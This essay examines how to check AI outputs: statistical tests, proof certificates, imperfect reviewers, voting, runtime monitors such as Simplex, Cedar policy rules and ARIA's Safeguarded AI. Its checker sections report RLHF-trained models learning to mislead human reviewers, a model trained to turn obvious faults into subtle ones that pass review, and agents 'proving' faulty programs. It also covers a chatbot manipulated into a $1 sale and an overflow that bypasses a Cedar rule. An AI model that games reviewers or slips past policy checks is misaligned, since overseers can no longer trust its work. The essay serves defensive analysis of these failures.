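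In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine how fast AI has its effects.

How companies train models explains part of this. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can run a program's tests or check a proof millions of times, but nobody can have lawyers judge millions of drafts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found that progress had sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, and cautioned that models may not have improved as fast at other work.

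According to METR, models are improving at open-ended tasks too, and some of the gap may come from how performance is measured. When experts disagree about quality, their scores vary more, so researchers need more results to detect the same improvement.

AI systems do best on tasks where a computer can check the result, and worst on those where people most want some other assurance. A company therefore can't use a model's record in programming as evidence that its legal advice is sound. It has to measure the legal advice separately, on enough cases to detect the errors that matter.

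### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose human professionals make an error in 5% of cases, and a regulator will accept an AI system if its error rate is at most 1 percentage point higher. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The regulator takes two risks: approving a system that is too inaccurate, and rejecting one that is good enough. If people and the system each handle a separate random sample of n cases, the usual approximation is

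n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / d²

Here p is the human error rate, q is the system's true error rate, and d is the difference between q and the highest rate the regulator would accept. The number 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of approving a system that is a full point worse than people, and 0.842 gives a system with error rate q an 80% chance of approval.

For a system that is exactly as good as people, p = q = 0.05 and d = 0.01. The result is 6.18 · 0.095 / 0.0001, or about 5,900 cases in each group. If each case took an hour to judge, as in GDPval, the judges would need 11,800 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person.

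A system that is clearly better than people needs far fewer cases. If its true error rate is 4%, it is 2 percentage points below the limit, and about 1,300 cases per group are enough. A stricter regulator who allowed a difference of only half a point would need about 23,500 cases per group to approve a system that performs as well as people.

Careless judges increase the number of cases the test needs. If they notice only half of all errors, both error rates appear to be 2.5%, and a real difference of 1 point looks like half a point. The regulator then has to set the limit at half a point and needs about 12,000 cases per group. If the judges miss a larger share of the system's errors than of people's, for instance because the system's errors are better written, adding cases will not correct the comparison.

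Even a successful test supports only a claim about average performance. A system could pass and still make all its errors on contracts for one kind of client, or make fewer but more expensive errors than people do.

### Prescriptions in Utah

A pilot program in Utah shows how a regulator can begin with much less evidence and then loosen supervision in stages, similar to how a junior doctor gains independence. On 5 October 2026, the state let an AI system from Nolla Health start issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the system's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

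If physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the 3/p bound would give 95% confidence that the system's error rate is below about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. If physicians themselves make errors in 5% of such cases, either result would show that the system makes errors less often than they do, without the 5,900 cases per group that the comparison above requires.

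A system that is only as accurate as those doctors would make about 25 errors in 500 cases. The physicians could then be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 7%, so they could not rule out a difference of 1 percentage point.

These bounds assume that the physicians recognise every error. When they approve a prescription, they see the system's choice before making their own, and may accept a drug they would not have chosen themselves. The first 500 patients may also differ from later ones, for example if cautious people wait until others have tried the service.

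The 500 reviews are likely to miss rare harms. If one prescription in 10,000 causes a serious reaction that a doctor would have prevented, there is only about a 5% chance that the reviews include one such case. Utah limits this danger by restricting the system to a short list of treatments that patients apply to their skin, which are generally less dangerous than pills.

The weekly sample matters because the system or its patients may change. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and an update caused an error in one prescription in 100, they would take about five weeks on average to find the first error.

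## Checking each output instead of proving the system that made it

An output checker is a program or person that accepts or rejects a single output, regardless of who or what produced it. For example, physicians in Utah can reject a bad acne prescription without knowing how an AI system chose it. If a checker never accepts a wrong output, people can use whatever it accepts without trusting the system that made it.

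### Certificates

Some programs make their results easy to check by adding a certificate, which is extra information that proves the result is right. Computer scientists call these programs certifying algorithms. Suppose a program finds that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. Two divisions confirm that 21 divides both numbers, but not that no larger number does. A certifying version would also output −3 and 7, because

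−3 · 1,071 + 7 · 462 = 21

Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. Division confirms that 21 divides both numbers, and 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left-hand side of this equation, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21. This arithmetic proves the answer even if the program that found it is full of bugs.

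Certificates can also be very long. A set of true-or-false values that satisfies a logical formula is a short certificate that the formula can be satisfied. But a proof that no such values exist may have to rule out an enormous number of cases. In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek solved a problem about whole numbers with a computer proof of this kind that took up 200 terabytes.

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied the idea to programs from untrusted suppliers. The supplier sends each program with a formal proof that it obeys the receiving computer's safety policy, for example that programs may read only certain parts of memory. The receiving computer works out from the program itself which theorem the proof must establish, then checks the proof. If someone alters the program on the way, the check will usually fail, and if it passes, the altered program also obeys the policy.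 The proof covers only the policy, so a safe program may still calculate the wrong results.

### The invariant subspace problem

AI systems have recently solved famous mathematical problems in ways that people can check. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, which concerns when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the counterexample is 216 characters long. A reader can confirm with ordinary algebra that this map meets the conjecture's condition, and that it cannot be reversed because it sends two different points to the same place.

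The invariant subspace problem needed a longer argument. It concerns ℓ², the space of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. A bounded operator is a linear rule that turns each list into another and stretches it by no more than a fixed factor. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves anything out of it, and closed if it contains all its limit points. The problem is whether every bounded operator on ℓ² has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

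Experts had made mistakes about the invariant subspace problem before. In January 2013, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer is yes, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew it. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that proves the answer is no. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that the paper constructs an operator as the limit of operators built from increasingly large finite-dimensional spaces, then derives a contradiction from the assumption that this operator has an invariant subspace of the required kind. An internal research model found the argument on 14 November, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and the company also published a proof in Lean.

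Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside check in which auditors rebuilt the Lean proof from its source files and ran three separate proof checkers, all of which accepted it. The proof skips no steps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The auditors also confirmed that the software would reject a bad proof. When they withheld one of the axioms, the checker under test rejected the proof. When they made the theorem false by deleting the word "closed", Lean rejected that version.

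The extra checkers were a sensible precaution. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem, which Claude had written in 11 days. Five days later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a tiny bogus proof of the same theorem that Lean displayed as checked because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1. The invariant subspace proof uses version 4.34.1, which includes the fix.

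People still had to confirm that the Lean theorem expresses the original problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes that no machine compares the Lean statement with the paper, and that Anthropic lists some differences between the two, such as an extra factor of two in one estimate. The auditors therefore expanded every definition in the Lean theorem and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces, such as ℓ², and not only the more general Banach spaces, for which mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s.

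In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) recommends this division of labour between people and proof checkers, and suspects that most of what people care about, even love, could be stated mathematically. But the auditors could compare the Lean theorem with a definition that mathematicians had agreed on for decades, and nobody has such a definition of love or of a good contract.

### Imperfect checkers

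Most checkers are much less reliable than a proof checker. Let g be the share of outputs that are right, r the share of right outputs that the checker rejects, and f the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The checker then accepts g(1 − r) right outputs and (1 − g)f wrong ones, so the share of accepted outputs that are right is

g(1 − r) / (g(1 − r) + (1 − g)f)

| Right before checking (g) | Right but rejected (r) | Wrong but accepted (f) | Right among accepted |
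|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 5% | 97.7% |
| 70% | 10% | 30% | 87.5% |
| 70% | 50% | 5% | 95.9% |
| 5% | 10% | 5% | 48.6% |

Rejecting half of the right outputs wastes a lot of work but barely affects the quality of the accepted outputs, while accepting more wrong ones lowers it far more. In the last row, a lawyer who misses only one bad draft in 20 still approves more bad drafts than good ones, because the model so rarely writes a good one.

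The rate f also depends on the system that produces the outputs. Suppose a model drafts 2,000 contracts, of which 1,400 are good, 570 have an obvious fault that the reviewer always catches, and 30 have a subtle fault that the reviewer never notices. The reviewer misses 30 of the 600 bad drafts, so f is 5%. The developer then trains the model to win the reviewer's approval. The obvious faults disappear, but only half of the 570 drafts that had them become good, and the other half now have subtle faults. The reviewer now misses every bad draft, so f rises to 100%.

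The model now writes 1,685 good drafts, or 84%, and 315 with subtle faults. But the reviewer misses every remaining fault, so f has risen to 100%. If the reviewer still rejects one good draft in ten, the share of accepted drafts that are good has fallen from 97.7% to 82.8%, even though the model has improved. Generating many drafts and keeping the one the reviewer rates highest can have the same effect without any training.

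Wen and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained language models on human approval and gave reviewers a few minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make the models more accurate, but reviewers became more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programs.

Even a reliable proof checker gives little protection if the AI system chooses what to prove. Lahiri tested AI agents on 103 correct Python programs and 103 faulty ones. When an agent could translate a program into a formal language and prove the result correct without further restrictions, it "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the faulty ones. The proofs passed the verifier, but those for the faulty programs could not have been about faithful translations.

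Lahiri then divided the work into stages and hid from the translating agent what it was supposed to prove. This system gave a verdict on only 128 of the 206 programs, but 92% of its verdicts were right. A language model that judged each program directly gave a verdict on all 206 and was right 72% of the time.

### Models trained to prove their answers

Developers can safely train a model against a checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer from any source. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call a model self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer and proves it to such a checker, which they call a verifier. In one experiment, they trained a small language model to find greatest common divisors and supply two numbers that prove each answer. It learned from examples of successful proofs and, in some versions, also from its own attempts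 that the verifier had accepted.

The verifier can also ask questions. Suppose a model claims that two networks of points and lines are different, rather than the same network with its points relabelled. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks the model which one it picked. A capable model can always answer correctly if the networks are different. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no clue, so any model will be right only half the time. A false claim therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

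The guarantee against wrong answers covers every input, including one an attacker has chosen, and every model, including a deceptive one. The model's success rate, however, is an average over a particular distribution of inputs, and researchers have to measure it. When the verifier rejects an output, the user knows not to rely on it. Checking outputs this way works only for tasks with an exact definition of a right answer, because otherwise nobody can build the verifier.

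### A million steps without an error

Small error rates become serious when a task has many steps. If a system makes an error on one step in 10,000, and the errors are independent, its chance of completing a million steps without one is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−100)

or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, nevertheless completed a task of this length with GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small language model. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves the disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes 1,048,575 moves.

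The MAKER system prompts a language model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move. MAKER repeats the prompt until one answer has k more votes than any other. It discards answers that are badly formatted or unusually long, because these are wrong more often.

If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

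1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

This is because every series of votes that the right answer wins by k has a counterpart, with the right and wrong votes swapped, that the wrong answer wins by k. The counterpart is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely as the original. With p = 0.99, MAKER would solve the whole puzzle about 34% of the time with k = 3 and about 99% of the time with k = 4. The actual run used k = 3 with a model that was right more than 99% of the time, and MAKER made no mistakes.

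The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The steps were much alike and the right answers were known in advance, so the researchers could estimate the error rate from a sample. Each move depended only on the current position and the previous move, so the model never had to read its own earlier work. That helped because *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier errors. A program could count the votes because right answers matched exactly, whereas two lawyers' good drafts of the same clause seldom match word for word.

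Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether language models can follow instructions for a very long time. They leave open which important tasks people can divide into such simple steps.

In *LEAD* (2026), Pushkin and Abbé tried similar voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two rows of n pieces. The model o4-mini succeeded in 76% of attempts with n = 11 (143 moves) but never with n = 13 (only 195 moves). On a few difficult moves, the model was wrong more than half the time, and in that case extra votes make the right answer less likely to win. If p = 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 but less than 2% with k = 10.

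Pushkin and Abbé's method has the model plan eight moves ahead whenever the votes differ. This raised o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 from zero to 76%. They also found that different models had trouble with different moves, so combining models might help.

### Errors that coincide

Engineers also hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, until Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested 27 versions of a missile-defence program. Programmers at two universities had written them from the same specification. Each version gave the right result on more than 99% of the million test inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict.

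Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced these failures to their causes. Some programmers had made equivalent logical mistakes, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same inputs. Voting can still help in such cases, but less than one would calculate by assuming that the versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who found that several versions can bring useful gains even when their failures are not independent.

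Language models share mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. Pairing the two most accurate models may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

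This also weakens a checker that is itself a language model. Suppose the checker answers each question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the first model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time in those cases, then f, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 0.5 · 0.6 = 30%. If the two matched only by chance, f would be about 17%. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges of this kind overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

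### When checking is easier than making

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in 2025 that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Verification is easiest when people agree on what is right and when a check is quick, accurate and easy to repeat on many attempts. Wei accepts that checking a solution can be harder than producing it. For example, checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it.

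*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) proposes pairing a language model with external checkers. The model suggests a plan, the checkers report what is wrong with it, and the model tries again until they all accept. Separate programs check correctness, while language models may judge only matters such as style. Models have become much better at planning since 2024, but external checkers are still useful for a model that rarely makes mistakes.

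Sudoku is well suited to checking each output. A program only has to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the original clues are unchanged. A solver may have to try many possibilities to find that grid. It is harder to check that a puzzle has only one solution, because a finished grid proves only that at least one exists.

A diagnosis is sometimes easy to check. If a system reports a broken bone and marks its position on the X-ray, a doctor can look there, but if it reports that nothing is broken, the doctor has to examine the whole image. Other diagnoses need a further test, which may be expensive or risky. Some can be confirmed only by waiting to see how the illness develops, and by then the patient may have had the wrong treatment.

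A program can quickly confirm that the cases cited in a legal opinion exist and that the quotations are accurate. A lawyer can read a cited case to see whether it supports the argument. But the opinion may omit an important case, and the lawyer has to repeat much of the research to find out. The lawyer must then judge whether the conclusion is sound, which takes much the same skill as writing the opinion. Developers can make some of this checking easier, for instance by having the system link every claim to a passage in a judgment, but the links won't reveal a case that the system never found.

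### How well reviewers catch errors

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. If reviewers of AI work behave similarly, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the system improves, so f will rise. The accepted work may still be more reliable, because there are fewer errors to miss.

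AI reviewers can be better than people at some kinds of checking. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that models caught more bugs in code than contractors paid to review it, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the models caught about as many real bugs as the models alone and reported fewer false ones.

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting known errors in the work they check. If they accept 30 of 100 faulty contracts, f is about 30% for errors of that kind. The planted errors should resemble those the AI system makes, since reviewers may catch a wrong date but overlook a missing clause. They should also be rare enough that reviewers do not expect them.

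This method needs contracts that everyone agrees are faulty, but professionals often disagree about quality, as GDPval's judges did. When experts disagree about whether a piece of work is acceptable, nobody can say for certain whether a reviewer was wrong to accept it.

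## Building reliable systems from proved and unproved parts

An aircraft in flight cannot wait for a better command the way a client can wait for a new draft after a lawyer rejects a contract, so its engineers also need a safe fallback. In runtime assurance, a simple trusted monitor watches an untrusted component and switches to the fallback when needed. Engineers can then use a component that nobody has proved correct, as long as they can establish that the monitor and the fallback work.

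### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha presented in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Simplex combines two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other (Crenshaw 2008).

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that bubble sort, a simple but slow method, is correct. They also have a much faster program that is too complicated to prove. Three precautions make the fast program safe to use:

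- It can touch the list only through a proved routine, which lets it rearrange items but never add, delete or change one.
- When it finishes, a proved check goes through the list once to confirm that it is in ascending order.
- A timer stops it if it takes too long.

If the fast program fails the check or runs out of time, the system uses bubble sort instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would still be true if a person did the sorting in its place.

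Control systems are harder, because often nobody can say whether a command is the right one. The monitor therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety after the command. If it could, the monitor lets the command through, even if a better one exists.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in service. Its normal flight-control software is complex and works well over a wide range of conditions. The backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that were simpler and had already been in use for more than 25 years. The 777 should fly only in conditions that the backup can also handle. Trust in the backup comes largely from its long record, so a fallback does not always need a proof.

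### A car that can always stop

Suppose a learned driving system controls a car that is d metres from a stationary obstacle and moving towards it at v metres per second. The fallback is to brake fully, which slows the car by b metres per second every second. The car then needs v²/(2b) metres to stop.

The monitor runs every τ seconds. In the worst case, the driving system accelerates at the car's maximum rate, a, until the next check. The monitor therefore lets it continue only if

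d ≥ vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check. The last is the distance it would then need to stop.

With v = 20 (72 kilometres per hour), τ = 0.1, a = 2 and b = 5, the right-hand side is 42.8 metres, so the driving system may continue if the car is 44.5 metres from the obstacle. If the car then accelerates as hard as possible, it is 42.5 metres from the obstacle at the next check and moving at 20.2 metres per second. The monitor now requires 43.6 metres, so it applies the brakes. The car needs 40.8 metres to stop, which leaves it about 1.7 metres short of the obstacle.

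The proof for all speeds and distances uses a loop invariant, d ≥ v²/(2b), meaning that the car can still stop. The monitor lets the driving system continue only if the invariant will be true at the next check. Otherwise the car brakes, which works because the invariant is true now. The proof does not depend on how the driving system chooses its commands, so the driving system can be a neural network with billions of parameters.

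Engineers still have to prove that the monitor and the braking software carry out this scheme. Sha lists three properties to verify:

- **Protection:** faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback. A proved microkernel such as seL4 can provide this separation.
- **Timeliness:** the monitor and the fallback always run on time.
- **Fault tolerance:** the fallback works despite every fault on a stated list.

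The proof assumes that the sensor measures the distance correctly, that the obstacle stays still and that the brakes achieve b = 5. If the road is wet and b is only 3, the car in the example hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, b is domain knowledge, like the belief about the landing gear at Warsaw.

Engineers can have the car estimate the road's grip, or let it drive only in places and weather where they have measured the grip. Assuming b = 1, as on ice, would make the car useless in a city, because the monitor would require 206 metres of clear road at this speed.

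A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. This one runs 36,000 times an hour, so if it gave a false alarm on one check in a million, the car would brake hard for no reason about every 28 hours. On a motorway, that could cause a crash.

Professional work often lacks a simple fallback. Nobody has a small proved program that drafts a plain but adequate contract, so the fallback is usually a lawyer. If a firm's system drafts 1,000 contracts a week and the checks reject 10% of them, the firm needs enough lawyers to draft 100 contracts a week at short notice.

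### Policy checks on an AI agent's requests

Some office work has an easier fallback, which is to do nothing. If an AI agent tries to pay an invoice, a program can block the payment, and usually the only harm is a delay.

A policy engine is a program that permits or refuses each request according to written rules. Amazon Web Services developed one called Cedar, and in December 2025 announced a service that uses it to check AI agents' requests. A company could write this Cedar rule for an agent that pays invoices:

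```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"invoices",
    action == Action::"pay",
    resource
) when {
    resource.approved && context.amount <= 1000
};
```

A rule written in Cedar might permit payments of up to $1,000 to approved suppliers. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it. Amazon's engineers modeled Cedar's engine in Lean and proved that the model has these properties. Customers use a separate program written in Rust, which the engineers compare with the model on millions of generated requests. The evidence about the running engine is therefore a proof about the model combined with tests that the two agree.

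A company that uses Cedar in this way can be sure that the engine permits no payment outside the rules, if the proofs and tests are good. To conclude that no unauthorised payment takes place, it must also know that:

- Every payment goes through the engine. An agent that has the bank password can avoid it.
- The engine receives accurate information. If the agent reports an amount of $100 and the bank pays $10,000, the rule does not help.
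- The rules cover series of payments. Cedar judges one request at a time, so the agent above could make fifty payments of $1,000 in a day. To set a daily limit, the company needs other software to supply the running total.

Even a daily limit can fail to block a payment. Suppose the company permits all payments to approved suppliers and adds a rule that forbids a payment if the amount plus the day's total exceeds $5,000. Cedar uses 64-bit integers and skips any rule that causes an error. If somebody requests an amount close to the largest 64-bit integer, about nine quintillion, the addition overflows, and Cedar skips the prohibition and permits the payment. The bank would surely reject such a large payment, but the engine should have rejected it first. The company can avoid the problem by making the limit a condition of the permission, because an error then means that no rule permits the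 payment.

In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) proposes checking an agent's whole plan before any of it runs. The agent writes its plan in a simple logical language, and the company writes its business rules in the same language. An SMT solver then searches for a case in which the plan would break a rule.

One of Meijer's examples is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell a car for $1. The agent's plan defines a set of possible deals, each with a customer, a car model and a price. The rules define the deals the dealer allows, all of which are at or above the minimum price for the model. The solver checks whether every deal in the plan is allowed. It finds that the $1 deal is not, so the plan never runs. Meijer would refuse every plan that the solver cannot prove safe, since the agent can easily write another.

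A permitted payment can still be a mistake. An approved supplier may send the same $900 invoice twice under different invoice numbers, and the agent may pay both. The company could forbid two equal payments to one supplier in the same month, but that would also block payment to a supplier who filled two identical orders. No rule of this kind can determine whether the company needed the goods. Somebody has to review a sample of the agent's payments to find out how often it spends money unwisely.

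### The arithmetic of layers

The company might therefore have an accountant check each payment after the policy engine. The chance that both layers miss a bad payment is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) · P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Suppose each of two layers fails once in 1,000 cases. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together once in a million cases. If the second layer fails in a tenth of the cases where the first fails, they fail together once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often. Testing each layer alone would not reveal the difference, because each still fails once in 1,000 cases overall.

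Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often fail together. Butler and Finelli's objection also applies, because the 3/p bound requires about three million tests to show that two layers fail together less than once in a million cases.

Adding layers does not solve the problem. Suppose each layer fails once in 1,000 cases for reasons of its own, and a shared cause defeats all of them once in 10,000:

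| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, per million cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 101 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 |

The second layer helps a great deal, but the third adds almost nothing. Removing the shared cause of failure would be better than adding a third layer. For example, the policy engine and the accountant may both rely on a program that reads amounts from scanned invoices. If that program misreads $9,000 as $900, neither will detect the error. The accountant could look at the original invoice instead.

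Proof has the same limit. Engineers may prove that the car's monitor and braking software are both correct, but if one faulty sensor gives both the wrong distance, the car can crash even though both proofs are valid.

These figures also apply only if any one layer can prevent the accident by itself. When every part has to work, as every move did in the million-step puzzle, adding parts makes a system less reliable.

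### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their design has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

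In the braking example, the world model is the equations of motion with the values of a and b, the specification is that the car never reaches the obstacle, and the proof uses the invariant. Dalrymple and colleagues want to do the same for far more complicated systems.

When nobody can rule out harm, the specification can limit its probability. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann) gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. An AI system that manages an electricity grid might have to prove that its plan raises the chance of a blackout by at most one in a million.

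Tegmark and Omohundro made a related proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). One of their examples is a DNA synthesis machine that makes a sequence only after receiving a proof that the sequence is safe.

### The dispute about world models

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove such things. Steve Omohundro replied that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together give physicists a complete theory of everyday phenomena. Engineers also have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits, and researchers have begun to write these in Lean.

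The reply is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can calculate the behaviour of a car or a cell from particle physics. Engineers use approximations that suit one purpose, and fill the gaps with measurements. The braking proof needs the value of b on that road on that day, not particle physics. Engineers can measure b and allow a margin, but for many biological effects they do not know what to measure.

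Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used testing library, discusses the DNA example in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a new sequence harmless would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. One could prove that a machine refuses every sequence on a list of known dangers. That proof would be useful, but it would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

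Hatfield-Dodds also argues that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. Engineers might do better to list the dangers that worry them and examine each directly. This is a good argument against treating the proof as the end of the work. But writing a model down helps people find its mistakes, so the two methods can support each other.

Another objection, from Hatfield-Dodds, is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The networks described earlier from the 2026 verification competition were far smaller. Hatfield-Dodds also points out that a proof about exact numbers may be irrelevant to a system that computes with rounded ones.

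Omohundro answers that nobody needs to verify the network, because the AI system can supply a proof with the program or control action it designs, and a small trusted checker can examine that proof. This is the strongest part of the reply, and the proofs that AI agents wrote in 2026 about Signal's encryption and 123 open-source libraries support it. Omohundro had mentioned experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and they were roughly right.

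Those proofs concern software, however, and progress since 2024 has been much greater in proving theorems than in modelling the world. Even within software, a proof about one program does not cover its effects on others. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. Proving that its ordinary requests never trigger an unknown bug in another company's database is much harder, because the programmer cannot see that database. *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) makes the same point about modern programs in general, which are parts of larger systems whose owners do not share their code.

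Omohundro would deal with this by having each owner prove that their own system withstands every input. That would work for databases, but not for a patient who takes the wrong medicine because of a confusing message, since nobody can prove anything comparable about people.

Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is that verified conventional software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People will therefore keep using learned systems for those tasks, such as drafting contracts, and have to manage the remaining risk in other ways.

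### Safeguarded AI and Keystone

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. According to Ammann, who now directs it, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals.

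In April 2025, nine teams started work on such applications, as University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports. ARIA has since changed direction twice:

- In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the required abilities anyway. The money went to tools for modelling and proof.
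- In 2026 it dropped the planned second round of applications to physical systems and chose cybersecurity instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the pace of AI progress as the reason. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The first nine projects may finish. One team has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people in the industry. But ARIA has given up the larger demonstration that would have tested the original design on physical systems. Ammann still lists physical systems among the later goals, with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller (the Simplex architecture). The programme ends in late 2027.

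ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, avoids much of the dispute about world models by focusing on cybersecurity. It argues that an attack through a network can only send bits to a program, and people can describe exactly how a program handles bits. The call excludes other kinds of attack, such as deceiving employees or tampering with a supplier's software. It estimates that purely technical attacks cause 30% to 40% of the cost of cybercrime, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

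ARIA also does not rely on proof alone. Its funding call explains that a specification may be incomplete and that attackers may use a route nobody considered. Each funded team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and then an independent team that has had access to all the work spends a week trying to break it. In the last week, the builders study the results and choose their next target. By November 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight such projects.

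One of them is Keystone, a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. Donaldson, one of its leaders, says the project aims to prove that the software that runs language models for users is correct. Such software often handles many customers' requests on one processor, so a fault could show one customer's text to another.

This software has a clear specification, which is unusual for a large system. A mathematical formula determines the probability of each possible next token from the model's parameters and the preceding text. Fast implementations differ greatly from the formula because they process many requests together and reuse earlier results. Keystone would prove that they still compute the same probabilities.

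Because of rounding, the result of a calculation can depend on the order of its operations. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Processing requests in a different order can therefore change the results slightly, so the specification must state how much difference is acceptable.

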